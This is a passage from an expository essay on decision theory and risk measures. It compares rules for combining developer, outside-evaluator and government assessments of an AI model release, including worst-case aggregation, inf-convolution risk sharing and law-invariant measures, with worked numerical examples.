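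Crès and colleagues show that this kind of rule follows from a Pareto condition, which requires the panel to respect certain judgments that all its members share. If every evaluator's figure for plan X is no higher than the average of that evaluator's figures for plans Y and Z, then the panel's figure for X must be no higher than the average of the panel's figures for Y and Z. The same must hold for weighted averages of any number of plans.

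This is stronger than requiring the panel to prefer a plan whenever all its members do. The median meets the weaker requirement but not the stronger one. In the earlier example with three evaluators who were each certain of a different state, each evaluator's figure for the mixture was the average of that evaluator's own figures for X and Y, but the panel's median was 0 for both plans and 5 for the mixture.

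The condition works in only one direction. Suppose two evaluators are each certain of a different state. Plan Y loses 10 in state 1 only, Z loses 10 in state 2 only, and X loses 5 in both. Each evaluator assigns 10 to one of Y and Z and 0 to the other, which averages to the 5 they assign to X. A panel that uses the worst-case rule assigns 10 to both Y and Z, because either evaluator could be right, and so prefers X. The condition allows this preference, which reflects the panel's extra caution about which evaluator is right.

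The theorem is about panels and evaluators who all use the maxmin rule and agree on the losses. It says that the Pareto condition holds exactly when the panel's figure is the highest weighted average over some closed, convex set of weightings. The main steps of the proof are:

1. If all the evaluators have the same figures for two plans, so must the panel. Its figure therefore depends only on theirs, and can't fall when theirs rise.
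2. Since everyone uses the maxmin rule, adding the same amount to all the evaluators' figures adds it to the panel's figure, and doubling theirs doubles the panel's.
3. The Pareto condition makes the panel's figure a convex function of the evaluators' figures. A flat plane can therefore touch its graph from below at any point, and the slopes of that plane are the weights. By step 1 they can't be negative, and by step 2 they add up to one.

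This argument is much like the one for writing a convex risk measure as a maximum over probability models, with evaluators in place of states. One can therefore also read each weighting as giving the probability that each evaluator is right.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the set of weightings should be. According to Crès and colleagues, the set may reflect both what the decision-maker knows about the experts' reliability and how averse the decision-maker is to uncertainty. Two panels with the same information could therefore reasonably choose different sets.

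The theorem is compatible with a result that seems to contradict it, from *Social choice of convex risk measures through Arrovian aggregation of variational preferences* (2010). That paper proves a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which a finite group that combines convex risk measures and satisfies certain conditions must have a dictator. One condition is *systematicity*, which in such theorems means that the group's answer to a question depends only on its members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. The weighted averages don't satisfy this, because they also depend on how large the evaluators' figures are. Crès and colleagues likewise point out that they don't use the independence axiom on which such impossibility results depend.

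### Between the average and the worst case

A panel can also keep all the evaluators but subtract a penalty from the figures it finds less credible. This applies the variational formula to the question of who is right. Suppose the panel subtracts nothing from D's figure, 3 from E's and 1 from G's. The results are 1.1, 7.5 and 4.95, so the combined figure is the largest, 7.5. At least one evaluator must have no penalty, or "no release" would get a figure below 0.

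A fixed penalty has less effect when the losses are larger. If every loss were ten times as large, E's figure would be 105, and subtracting 3 would hardly matter. A panel that wants its doubts about E to count equally whatever the size of the losses should limit E's weight instead.

The *smooth* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji uses every evaluator's figure. Crès and colleagues describe the decision-maker as combining the expected utilities non-linearly rather than focusing on the lowest. For losses, the panel transforms each figure with a function that curves upwards, averages the results and then reverses the transformation, so high figures count for more than in an ordinary average.

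With an exponential function, this is the entropic risk measure applied to the uncertainty about which evaluator is right. With equal weights and a tolerance of 10, the combined figure is 6.6. It rises to 7.2 with a tolerance of 5, to 8.5 with 2 and to 9.4 with 1. It approaches the ordinary average of 5.85 at very high tolerances and the worst case of 10.5 at very low ones.

The same formula describes Hansen and Sargent's "multiplier preferences". Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* shows how to measure their parameters from people's choices. For example, the panel could ask itself which figure, if known for certain, would be as bad as a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 10. An answer of about 7.2 would mean a tolerance of 5.

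Other smooth rules needn't be convex risk measures. If the panel squares the figures, averages them and takes the square root, the result is 7.0. Adding a sure loss of 10 to the plan raises every evaluator's figure by 10, but the combined figure rises only to 16.3, not to the 17.0 that the translation axiom requires.

Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos (2022), in *Convex Risk Measures for the Aggregation of Multiple Information Sources*, start from a central model, the probability model with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances from the evaluators' models. They then consider all probability models, including ones that no evaluator holds, and penalise each according to how far its sum exceeds the central model's. A parameter sets the degree of uncertainty aversion. As this parameter rises from zero, the risk figure starts at the expected loss under the central model and never falls, but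 it can't exceed the largest possible loss.

The result depends on how one measures distance. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos prefer the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one model into another. They also consider relative entropy. If relative entropy replaces squared distance, the central model is the logarithmic pool, and with a proportional penalty the risk figure is the pool's entropic risk measure. In the worked case, the logarithmic pool's expected loss is 4.12, and the entropic measure raises this to 6.8 with a tolerance of 1,000 and to 12.2 with a tolerance of 500.

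The last figure is higher than any evaluator's expected loss, which can't happen under the earlier rules in this section. A figure this high makes sense if the panel worries that all the evaluators may be wrong. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, distinguish this concern from uncertainty about which of several models is right.

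### One pessimistic distribution

A panel can take the highest of the evaluators' risk figures, or it can combine their models into a single pessimistic distribution of losses and compute the risk figure from that. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (Mao, Wang and Wu, 2023) compares the two approaches. The second never gives a lower figure than the first, as long as the risk measure is consistent with the ordering of distributions used to build the combined one.

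The stricter of the two main methods takes, for each size of loss, the highest probability that any evaluator assigns to exceeding it. In the worked case, the highest probability of a loss above 0 is G's 10%, and the highest probability of a loss above 10 is E's 1%. The resulting pessimistic distribution has a 90% chance of no harm, a 9% chance of a serious incident and a 1% chance of a catastrophe. Its expected loss is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9, compared with 10.5 under the worst-case rule.

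For each evaluator, the milder method calculates the average amount by which losses exceed each threshold, counting losses below the threshold as zero. It then uses the highest average at each threshold. In the worked case, E's average is the highest at every threshold, so the pessimistic distribution is E's own and the expected loss is 10.5. E therefore also has the highest figure under every risk measure that respects this ordering, including expected shortfall.

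The two approaches can differ even with the milder method. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of only 50 and the panel uses expected shortfall over the worst 8% of cases. E and G then each have an expected shortfall of 12.5 and D's is lower, so the worst-case figure is 12.5. The pessimistic distribution has a 1% chance of losing 50, a 5% chance of losing 10 and a 4% chance of losing 5, although no state has a loss of 5. Its expected shortfall is 13.75.

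An equal mixture of E's and G's models also has an expected shortfall of 13.75. Mao and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the milder method agrees with the worst-case rule for expected shortfall if the panel considers all mixtures of the evaluators' models as well as the models themselves. So the higher figure reflects uncertainty about which evaluator is right, and the panel overlooks this uncertainty if it only compares their separate figures. For value-at-risk, the worst-case rule always agrees with the stricter method.

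Mao and colleagues also tested the approaches on losses from Apple shares, using the historical distribution and three they fitted to the data. At every level they studied, the pessimistic distribution had a higher expected shortfall than any of those four distributions. A panel that builds the pessimistic distribution can also use it in simulations or with another risk measure. But the panel has to build a new one for each plan, because it describes only that plan's losses.

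A single probability model for the states generally can't replace the worst-case rule for all plans. For a plan where only catastrophes cause a loss, the worst-case figure is E's 10, and for one where only serious incidents do, it is G's 0.95. A model that matched both would give 10.95 for the original plan, but the worst-case figure is 10.5. Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein (2022), in *Risk measures under model uncertainty*, find conditions under which one model, such as a weighted mixture, is enough. However, their risk measures depend on which events are possible, not how probable they are. With such a measure, D's 0.1% chance of a catastrophe would count as much as E's 1%, so there would be no conflicting assessments to combine.

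### Additional evaluators and outliers

Under the worst-case rule, an additional evaluator can only raise the combined risk figure or leave it unchanged. If each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly rejecting an acceptable release, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three evaluators and 65% with ten. The rule therefore gives a developer a reason to invite as few evaluators as possible, which is a serious problem when participation is voluntary.

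A panel can respond by fixing the list of evaluators before anyone reports a figure, and by limiting their weights. If a fourth evaluator who estimates an expected loss of 2 joins the panel, and the panel now allows each member a weight between 0.15 and 0.4, the combined figure falls from 7.255 to 6.45. Evidence can lower the figure even under the pure worst-case rule. If the fourth evaluator runs a test that reassures E, E's figure falls.

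A single outlying assessment can determine the result, even if it is wrong. If E's expected loss rose to 500, so would the worst-case figure. Limiting each weight to between 0.2 and 0.5 would lower that figure only to 252, so E would still block the release at any allowance considered here. The median would ignore the outlier, but it isn't convex.

The best reply is probably to examine the outlier's reasons before applying the rule. The panel could exclude a figure if it finds a specific error under criteria set in advance, but not merely because the figure is high. The rule is also sensitive to outliers only when they are high, so a developer that reports far too little risk can't pull the combined figure below the highest of the others. This is useful when the developer has the most to gain from a release.

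### The cost of withholding a model

The worst-case rule, as applied so far, assigns withholding the model a loss of zero. But withholding may also cause harm, for example if the model could have helped to repair insecure software. The panel can include this harm by treating withholding as a plan with its own losses. If all three evaluators expect a loss of 8 from withholding the model, the panel withholds it because 8 is less than 10.5, but if they expect a loss of 12, the panel releases it.

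Even then, the rule may seem too cautious. In the first case, withholding the model is 6.9 worse than releasing it if D is right, while releasing it is only 2.5 worse than withholding it if E is right. Leonard Savage's *minmax regret* rule chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest, which here means releasing the model. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their rule corresponds to Abraham Wald's criterion of minimising the largest loss, not to Savage's.

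With only these two options and an agreed cost of withholding, the regret rule leads to release if that cost is above 5.8. This threshold is the average of the evaluators' highest and lowest figures, so D's figure, the lowest, affects it as much as E's, the highest.

Adding a third option can also reverse the regret rule's choice between the first two. Suppose the developer offers to delay the release, and D, G and E expect losses of 12, 9 and 2 from this plan. If E is right, the expected loss from releasing the model now is 8.5 higher than from delaying it. The largest regret is then 8.5 for releasing, 6.9 for withholding and 10.9 for delaying. The panel would now withhold the model instead of releasing it, although nobody has learned anything new. The worst-case rule avoids this because a plan's worst-case loss doesn't depend on which other plans are available.

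### Decisions that reverse over time

A panel that uses the worst-case rule may abandon its own plan even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a model will take a safety test. If it fails, the developer must retrain it, at a loss of 20. If it passes, the panel can release it, or withhold it at a loss of 8. Two evaluators disagree about how likely the model is to pass and how dangerous it would be if it did.

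| | Chance of passing | Expected loss from release after passing | Plan to release if it passes | Plan to withhold even if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 90% | 12 | 12.8 | 9.2 |
| Second evaluator | 50% | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| Highest figure | | 12 | 12.8 | 14 |

Before the test, the panel plans to release the model if it passes, because 12.8 is lower than 14. After the model passes, the panel withholds it, because the expected loss is 12 from releasing it and 8 from withholding it. Deciding alone, the first evaluator would withhold the model both before and after the test, and the second would release it both times. The panel reverses its decision because a different evaluator determines the worst case after the test.

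*Dynamic Variational Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini) gives a condition that makes variational preferences consistent over time. The panel can then work backwards from the last decision. In this example, it would also have to consider combinations of the evaluators' views, such as the second evaluator's 50% chance of passing with the first evaluator's expected loss of 12. The plan to release the model then has a worst-case figure of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 16, while the plan to withhold it stays at 14. The panel would withhold the model both before and after the test. Because 16 is higher than either evaluator's own figure for the release plan, consistency makes the panel even more cautious.

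The panel could instead commit before the test to releasing the model if it passes. This keeps the worst-case figure at 12.8, but if the model passes, the panel must release it even though applying the panel's own rule at that point would mean withholding it.

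## Sharing the risk among several parties

The rules so far combine different opinions about a fixed loss, whereas a sharing rule divides the loss among the parties. A developer, its insurer and the government might agree on how much each pays in each possible outcome, and each would then assess only its own share. The rule selects the split that minimizes the sum of their risk figures.

That lowest total is the *inf-convolution* of the parties' risk measures. For a loss X and two parties with measures ρ₁ and ρ₂:

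combined figure = lowest value of ρ₁(X₁) + ρ₂(X₂) over all splits with X₁ + X₂ = X

The shares must add up to X in every state, but nothing else limits them. A party's share can be larger than the whole loss. It can also be negative, which means the party gains in that state.

Suppose a release could lead to a hacking disaster or a biological disaster, each with a loss of 1,000. One insurer thinks the hacking disaster has a probability of at most 0.2% and the biological one at most 1%, while another insurer thinks the reverse. To be cautious, each calculates expected losses from the highest probabilities it considers possible, so either would calculate an expected loss of 2 + 10 = 12 for covering both disasters. If each covers only the disaster it thinks less likely, each calculates an expected loss of 2, for a total of 4. The best split never has a higher total than the lowest figure any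 one party would calculate for covering everything, because giving everything to that party is one of the possible splits.

Minimising the total, rather than applying a fairer criterion, ensures that no other split would make some party better off and none worse off. Melnikov (2025) proves in *A General Theory of Risk Sharing* that the splits with this property are exactly those with the lowest total. If a split with a lower total existed, the parties who gained from it could compensate the others with fixed payments. These payments would not change the total because, by the translation axiom, each raises one party's figure by as much as it lowers another's.

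### Why the penalties add

Choose any probability model Q and any split of X. Since a convex measure takes the highest expected loss after penalties, each party's figure is at least the expected loss of its share under Q, minus its penalty for Q. The expected losses of the shares add up to the expected loss of X, so

ρ₁(X₁) + ρ₂(X₂) ≥ expected loss of X under Q − [α₁(Q) + α₂(Q)]

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the parties split the loss, so every Q gives a lower bound on the total.

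The highest of these floors is the combined figure itself. To see this, we can work out the penalty function of the inf-convolution. A convex measure's penalty for Q is the largest amount by which the expected loss under Q can exceed the risk figure, over all conceivable losses. For the inf-convolution, we have to search over all losses and all ways to split them, which is the same as choosing X₁ and X₂ freely. The excess then has two separate parts, one for each party. The largest value of the first is α₁(Q) and the largest value of the second is α₂(Q), so

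penalty of the inf-convolution for Q = α₁(Q) + α₂(Q)

The inf-convolution is also convex, because mixing the best splits of two plans gives a possible split of the mixed plan. With finitely many states, its value is therefore the highest result, across all probability models, of expected loss minus the sum of the parties' penalties, provided that the total risk has a lower bound across all splits. Such a bound exists if some probability model gets a finite penalty from every party.

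The worst-case rule gives each probability model the lowest penalty that any evaluator assigns it, so a model can affect the result if even one evaluator takes it seriously. Under sharing, by contrast, one party can exclude a model by dismissing it.

### Union, average and intersection

For coherent measures, every penalty is either zero or infinite. The penalties therefore sum to zero only for the probability models that every party admits, so only those models remain.

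Suppose one party thinks the probability of a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 0.4%, and another thinks it is between 0.3% and 1%. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and nothing else would cause a loss.

| Rule | Probability models it uses | Range for a catastrophe | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Those that either party admits | 0.1% to 1% | 10 |
| Equal averaging | Averages of one model from each party | 0.2% to 0.7% | 7 |
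| Sharing | Those that both parties admit | 0.3% to 0.4% | 4 |

The highest probability of a catastrophe is 1% under the worst-case rule, 0.7% under averaging and 0.4% under sharing. The parties reach the figure of 4 by giving the whole loss to the first party. No split gives a lower figure, because both parties consider a probability of 0.4% possible.

The intersection isn't necessarily a sensible compromise, even if it looks like the parties' common ground. It excludes a probability of 1% merely because the first party has ruled it out, whether or not that party has good reasons. If the second party found evidence for 1% and the first ignored it, the combined figure would stay at 4.

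Adding a party has the opposite effect from adding an evaluator under the worst-case rule. It can only lower the total or leave it unchanged, because the other parties can always give the new one a share of zero. A developer who wanted a low figure would therefore have a reason to invite many parties, preferably including one that considers catastrophes almost impossible.

### Betting on the disagreement

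Now suppose the second party's range is 0.5% to 1%, so it no longer overlaps with the first party's. The first party could promise to pay the second 1,000 if a catastrophe happens. This promise costs the first party at most 4 in expected loss and is worth at least 5 to the second, so both would consider it a good deal at a fee of 4.5. Each such promise lowers the total by 1, and the parties can make as many as they like.

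With the original ranges, they wouldn't make this bet, because the first party would want at least 4 for the promise and the second could be sure only that it was worth 3.

If the developer (D), the outside evaluator (E) and the government institute (G) in the worked case each minimise expected loss under a single probability model, they have no model in common. D first takes the whole loss, which gives a total expected loss of 1.1. D then promises to pay E 1,000 if there is a catastrophe. This raises D's expected loss by 0.1% × 1,000 = 1 and lowers E's by 1% × 1,000 = 10, so the total falls by 9, to −7.9. After 1,000 such promises it is −8,998.9. The total can fall without limit, so the inf-convolution is minus infinity. This result doesn't depend on the release, because the same promises would lower the total just as much if there were no loss to share.

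*Sharing Beliefs* (Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues, 1999) studies when people with multiple priors bet against one another. It assumes that they are averse to ordinary risk and that their combined wealth is the same in every state, so there is nothing to insure. It proves that the best allocations involve no bets exactly when everyone has at least one prior in common, which means people can disagree somewhat without wanting to bet. If each person had only one prior, any difference would lead to a bet. Billot and colleagues note that people bet much less than this would suggest, and consider it evidence that many of them don't have a single prior.

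Sharing a loss can make it appear smaller even when every two parties have a prior in common, if no prior is common to all of them. Suppose there are three states and three parties. The first party believes only that state 1 has a probability of at most 30%, the second believes the same of state 2, and the third of state 3. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but all three together are not, because the probabilities would add up to at most 90%. If the parties share a certain loss of 10 so that each bears all of it in the state it considers unlikely, each calculates an expected loss of at most 3, and the total appears to be only 9. No two of them could make the loss appear smaller by sharing it between themselves.

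Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use two examples to distinguish such bets from real risk sharing. In the first, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, while Bill thinks the chance is one third. Each stakes a dollar and expects to gain 33 cents, but no single probability would make both of them want the bet. In the second, Agnes needs $1 million for a start-up that she thinks has a 90% chance of success, but she doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, a venture capitalist who doesn't mind risk, thinks the chance is only 30% but will invest in return for half the profit. They also disagree, but the deal would still suit both of them if they agreed on either probability, because Barry is better able to bear the risk.

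### Entropic measures with different probabilities

Parties who use the entropic risk measure bet only a limited amount, because the measure weights large losses exponentially. *Optimal Risk Sharing with Different Reference Probabilities* (Acciaio and Svindland, 2009) solves this case for two parties, and the same method works for three.

A party's penalty for Q is its tolerance θ times the relative entropy of Q from its own probabilities. Let Θ be the sum of the three tolerances. The summed penalty is then the total, over all states, of

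Q × [Θ ln Q − θ_D ln P_D − θ_E ln P_E − θ_G ln P_G]

The last three terms are equal to −Θ ln g, where g is the geometric average of the three probabilities for that state, weighted by tolerance. These averages are the logarithmic pool before rescaling. They add up to a number Z, which is less than 1 unless the parties agree completely. Since g is Z times the pooled probability,

summed penalty = Θ × (relative entropy of Q from the logarithmic pool) − Θ ln Z

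The first term is the penalty function of an entropic measure. The second is the same for every Q, so

combined figure = entropic figure under the logarithmic pool, with tolerance Θ, + Θ ln Z

In the worked case, Z is 0.9822. With a tolerance of 1,000 for each party, the constant is 3,000 × ln 0.9822 = −53.9. The entropic figure of the release under the pool is 4.8, so the combined figure is −49.1. If the developer doesn't deploy the model, the loss is zero in every state and only the constant remains. Deployment therefore raises the combined figure by about 4.8, from −53.9 to −49.1.

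Taken literally, −49.1 would mean that releasing a dangerous model is better than a sure gain of 49. The negative figure actually comes from the bets. In each state, a party bears a part of the loss in proportion to its tolerance, plus a side bet equal to

θ × ln(g / the party's own probability for that state)

The side bets add up to zero. Each party takes on losses in the states it considers less likely than the others do and receives gains in the states it considers more likely. With deployment, the best split looks like this:

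| Party | No harm | Serious incident | Catastrophe | Party's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | −48 | 1,290 | 1,637 | −16.36 |
| Outside evaluator E | 2 | −319 | −665 | −16.36 |
| Government institute G | 46 | −961 | 28 | −16.36 |
| Total | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | −49.1 |

All three expect to benefit from this split, including G, who pays 46 in the most likely state in return for 961 after a serious incident. But in a catastrophe the outside evaluator would now gain 665, leaving it little incentive to prevent one, and D would owe more than the entire loss. *Risk Sharing under Heterogeneous Beliefs without Convexity* (Liebrich, 2021) gives the formula for two parties and explains why such splits are awkward. Parties that use the same probabilities can usually find a best split in which all their shares rise and fall together, so nobody profits from a larger total loss or has a reason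 to misreport it. This is usually impossible when their probabilities differ.

The total is also useless as a measure of danger. Suppose E raises its probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 10% and lowers its probability of no harm to 85%. The total falls from −49.1 to −126.8, because bets are more profitable when the parties disagree more. The difference deployment makes to the total is more informative, and it rises from 4.8 to 10.2.

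Even this difference assumes that the parties could settle their bets without deployment, which might be possible if they bet on a hidden property of the model that would come to light anyway. If they could find out who was right only by deploying the model, the figure without deployment would be zero, and the rule would favour deployment because it would let them bet.

The logarithmic pool arises here as a market price, without anyone choosing it. The parties trade until they all value a small additional contract equally. Without deployment, the price of a promise to pay 1,000 in a catastrophe settles at 3.75, which matches the pool's probability of 0.375%. Norman (2026), in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, credits the geometric average to work by Wilson in 1968 and adds that traders with logarithmic utility would instead produce an arithmetic average. So the type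 of pool depends on the traders' attitudes to risk, which are not evidence of how dangerous the AI is.

The weights in the pool have the same problem, because they reflect each party's tolerance for risk, not its expertise. If D's tolerance were 8,000 instead of 1,000, perhaps because it had become richer, D would have 80% of the weight and deployment would add only 1.7. With an allowance of 4, the panel would then accept the release instead of refusing it, even though nobody had changed their mind about the model.

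For more general attitudes to risk, Norman shows that a single decision-maker with multiple priors can represent a market of people with conflicting beliefs, even though each person has only one prior. This representation describes how the market behaves but doesn't make its beliefs correct.

### When a best split exists

The parties' total risk can have a lower limit that no split reaches, in which case there is no best split. Acciaio and Svindland look for conditions under which two parties with different probabilities can always find one. They have in mind banks and insurers that keep their internal models secret from competitors but still want to exchange some risks, such as natural disasters. The parties agree on a finite list of scenarios, and each assesses its risk with a convex measure that depends only on the distribution of losses under its own probabilities.

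For a best split to exist, both parties must consider every scenario possible. If D gave a catastrophe zero probability, E could pass any amount of loss in that state to D without raising D's figure, so E would always want to pass on more. One party must also give the other's probability model a finite penalty, and at least one of two further conditions must hold. The first is that the parties can't gain by betting when there is no loss to share. The second is more technical, and the entropic measure meets it, which is why the worked case has a best split despite the betting.

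Their counterexamples show how the search can fail when neither condition holds. A simple version of one has two states. The first party uses expected loss and gives the second state a probability of 75%. The second party gives that state 50% and uses the average of its expected loss and its entropic measure with a tolerance of 1. If the first party transfers a loss of 1 in the second state to the second party, the total of their two figures changes from 0 to −0.190. With a transfer of 5, it is −0.343. Larger transfers bring the total ever closer to −0.347 without reaching it. Each extra unit transferred lowers the first party's figure by 0.75 and raises the second party's by an amount that approaches 0.75 but always stays below it.

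Liebrich extends the existence result to any finite number of parties and to losses that can take infinitely many values. The risk measures needn't be convex, but a party's measured risk must never fall when its losses become larger or more spread out. The parties must agree on what would follow from each of a finite number of shocks, but may disagree about how likely the shocks are. For example, they might agree on the distribution of damage after a successful attack on a power grid but disagree about the chance of an attack.

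The probability models they admit must also overlap, and at most one party may use a measure as lenient as expected loss, unless all such parties have the same probabilities. This last condition rules out the three evaluators who minimise expected loss. Liu, Tsanakas and Wei (2024) show in *Risk sharing with Lambda Value-at-Risk under heterogeneous beliefs* that cautious measures don't help if the disagreement is total. If each of two parties is certain of an event that the other considers impossible, they can bet without limit under any measures that obey the translation axiom and depend only on the distribution of losses under each party's own beliefs.

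Melnikov's theory allows infinitely many parties, each too small to affect the total, either alone or alongside a few large ones. This would suit a scheme in which a developer and the state bear large shares and millions of policyholders or taxpayers bear the rest. The main result carries over, with the sum of the penalties replaced by an integral. Melnikov also finds that an infinite population may have no efficient split, for a reason that can't arise with finitely many parties. Suppose everyone has the same probabilities and uses expected shortfall, but some consider only the very worst cases and others a larger share of the bad ones. With finitely many parties, the least cautious one can take the whole loss. In an infinite population, there may always be a slightly less cautious group to pass it to.

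### Where sharing fits

The inf-convolution is a way to decide who should bear a loss, and it makes sense only if the parties can choose who bears it. Righi and Moresco (2020), in *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures*, say that it is not suitable for combining several risk measures of one fixed position. Evaluators who disagree about a release are normally assessing one fixed position. If D, E and G only give opinions about harm to the public, D's confidence that a catastrophe is unlikely doesn't mean that D will bear the loss if one happens.

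Dividing a loss among parties can even reduce the measured risk to zero. Righi and Moresco connect their work to regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm reduces its capital requirement by splitting a position into pieces. In the worked case, each evaluator's value-at-risk at the 1% level is 10. D could take the loss from a serious incident, which it considers 1% likely, and G could take the loss from a catastrophe, which it considers 0.5% likely, leaving E with nothing. Each would then have a value-at-risk of 0, so the total would also be 0, although a catastrophe would still cause a loss of 1,000.

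A liability scheme is a better use for the operation. The developer, insurers and the state can sign contracts about who pays, and each has a reason to think carefully about its own share. The scheme should still exclude pure bets. It can do this by giving every party a fixed, non-negative percentage of the loss. *Extremal Mean-Variance Functionals over Wasserstein Balls* (2026) does so for parties who disagree about the distribution of losses and doubt their own models. *Bilateral risk sharing with heterogeneous beliefs and exposure constraints* limits the exposure of two parties, who may even disagree totally about probabilities.

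With fixed percentages and expected loss, the best split in the worked case gives everything to D, for a total of 1.1. Sharing then amounts to choosing the most optimistic evaluator. The same happens with the entropic measure and a tolerance of 1,000, where the total is D's own 1.8. With a tolerance of 200, D's figure for the whole loss is 27.6, and it pays to share:

| Party | Percentage of the loss | Loss in a catastrophe | Party's own figure |
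|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | 60% | 600 | 3.8 |
| Government institute G | 27% | 270 | 3.0 |
| Outside evaluator E | 13% | 130 | 1.9 |

The total is about 8.8. D can pay G and E slightly more than the 5.0 they need to take their shares and still be far better off than on its own. G and E would also accept these payments if they adopted D's probabilities, because they would then consider their shares less risky. So this is risk sharing, as in the start-up example, and everyone still loses if there is a catastrophe. In practice, an insurer would be a better partner than an outside evaluator, whose judgment should not depend on its financial interests.

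The parties must also be able to pay. If D promises to bear 600 but has assets of only 100, it may ignore the 500 it could never pay. That 500 falls back on the victims, who never agreed to the split. Each party's share should therefore be limited to what it can pay, or the party should be required to hold enough capital or insurance in advance.

Money can't repair every harm. Gilboa and colleagues mention nuclear power as a decision that a country has to make for everyone, because individuals can't each choose their own outcome. Releasing an AI model that might cause a catastrophe seems similar. A contract between the developer and an insurer does nothing for people who would die in the catastrophe, and they may have no part in negotiating it.

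A panel can separate the two kinds of loss. Suppose D has the money to compensate fully for a serious incident and for 300 of the 1,000 lost in a catastrophe. If D bears this part, its expected loss is 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 300 = 0.4. The remaining 700 falls on outsiders, so the panel needs a rule for combining opinions about it. The worst-case rule uses E's probability of 1% and gives an expected loss of 7, for a total of 7.4. The linear pool gives 3.7, for a total of 4.1. With an allowance of 5, the panel would refuse the release under the worst-case rule but accept it under the linear pool.

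## When only the distribution of losses counts

A panel can share a loss or pool probabilities logarithmically only if it has every evaluator's probability for every state. It would be simpler if each evaluator submitted only a *distribution of losses*, which lists the possible losses and their probabilities. In the worked case, the developer (D) would report a 98.9% chance of losing nothing, a 1% chance of losing 10 and a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, but not what might cause these losses.

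The panel needs only the distribution of losses if it uses a *law-invariant* risk measure, which gives the same figure to any two plans with the same distribution. ("Law" is another word for distribution.) The distribution depends on whose probabilities one uses, so a measure is law-invariant under a particular probability model, its *reference probability*. Expected loss, expected shortfall, value-at-risk and the entropic measure are law-invariant under the probabilities used to calculate them.

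### Why a regulator might want it

Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, consider law invariance fundamental because it connects risk measures to statistics. An evaluator can estimate the distribution of losses from data and compute a law-invariant risk measure from that distribution alone. The distribution also contains no trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon.

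A regulator can also prescribe one formula for everybody. The resulting figures are comparable if the formula has the property that Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021) call strong law invariance in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*. With this property, a plan assessed under D's model gets the same figure as a plan assessed under the outside evaluator's (E's) model if both have the same distribution of losses.

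The loss distributions of two plans don't determine the loss distribution of both together. Suppose each plan has a 1% chance of losing 1,000. If the same event triggers both losses, there is a 1% chance of losing 2,000, and the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases is 2,000. If the losses never occur together, there is a 2% chance of losing 1,000, and the expected shortfall is 1,000. The regulator would have to ask for the combined plan's distribution as well.

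### Kusuoka's representation

In 2001 Shigeo Kusuoka worked out what all coherent law-invariant measures look like, and Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin later extended his result to convex ones. Every such measure is built from expected shortfalls:

ρ(X) = maximum over all mixtures m of [average of X's expected shortfalls, weighted by m, − penalty for m]

A mixture is a weighted average of expected shortfalls over different shares of the worst cases. It might give half the weight to the worst 1% and half to the worst 100%, where the shortfall is the expected loss. For D this gives 0.5 × 109 + 0.5 × 1.1 ≈ 55. For coherent measures, every penalty is again zero or infinite.

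The result follows because a coherent measure is the worst expected loss over a set of probability models. If the measure is law-invariant, the set can't single out particular events. If one model in the set makes an event with a probability of 1% five times as likely, other models in the set must do the same for every other event with that probability. The worst model is therefore the one that raises the probabilities of the largest losses the most. Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues (2018), in *Law-invariant insurance pricing and its limitations*, express this as a formula that ranks the cases from best to worst and multiplies each loss by a weight that never falls as the cases get worse. Expected shortfall over the worst 1% gives those cases a weight of 100 and all others a weight of 0, and any set of weights that never falls is a mixture of expected shortfalls over different percentages.

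A panel can therefore sometimes compare distributions before it has chosen a measure. In the worked case, E's expected shortfall is at least as high as that of D and of the government institute (G) for every share of the worst cases. So E's figure is at least as high as theirs under any convex law-invariant measure the panel prescribes.

Kusuoka's result and most of the theorems below assume that probability is *finely divisible*, which means that any event contains events of every smaller probability.

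### Sharing a loss under one common probability

Suppose the parties sharing a loss all accept the same reference probability, perhaps a pooled one they have agreed on. If their risk measures are convex and law-invariant and satisfy the translation axiom and a mild continuity condition, the lowest total risk they can reach by splitting the loss is also a convex law-invariant measure. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi studied this problem for bounded losses. Gao, Leung and Xanthos (2026), in *On Prudence of Risk Measures*, credit a more general result to Filipović and Svindland. Chen, Gao and Xanthos (2018) extended that result to wider classes of losses in *The Strong Fatou Property of Risk Measures*.

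In this case, there is also a best split in which each share depends only on the total loss and never falls when the total rises. Apart from fixed payments, nobody bears more than the whole loss, and nobody profits from a catastrophe as E did in the earlier split under different probabilities.

Such a split also explains why the lowest total is law-invariant. If two plans have the same distribution of total losses, the parties can split the second plan's losses by the formula they used for the first, and each share will have the same distribution under both plans. The second plan's lowest total is therefore no higher than the first's, and the same argument with the plans swapped shows that it is no lower.

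For example, suppose D, E and G all adopt the linear pool of their probabilities and use the entropic measure with a tolerance of 200. If one party takes the whole loss, its figure is 116.3. The best split gives each party a third, so each loses 333 in a catastrophe. Each party's figure is then 4.7, for a total of 14.1.

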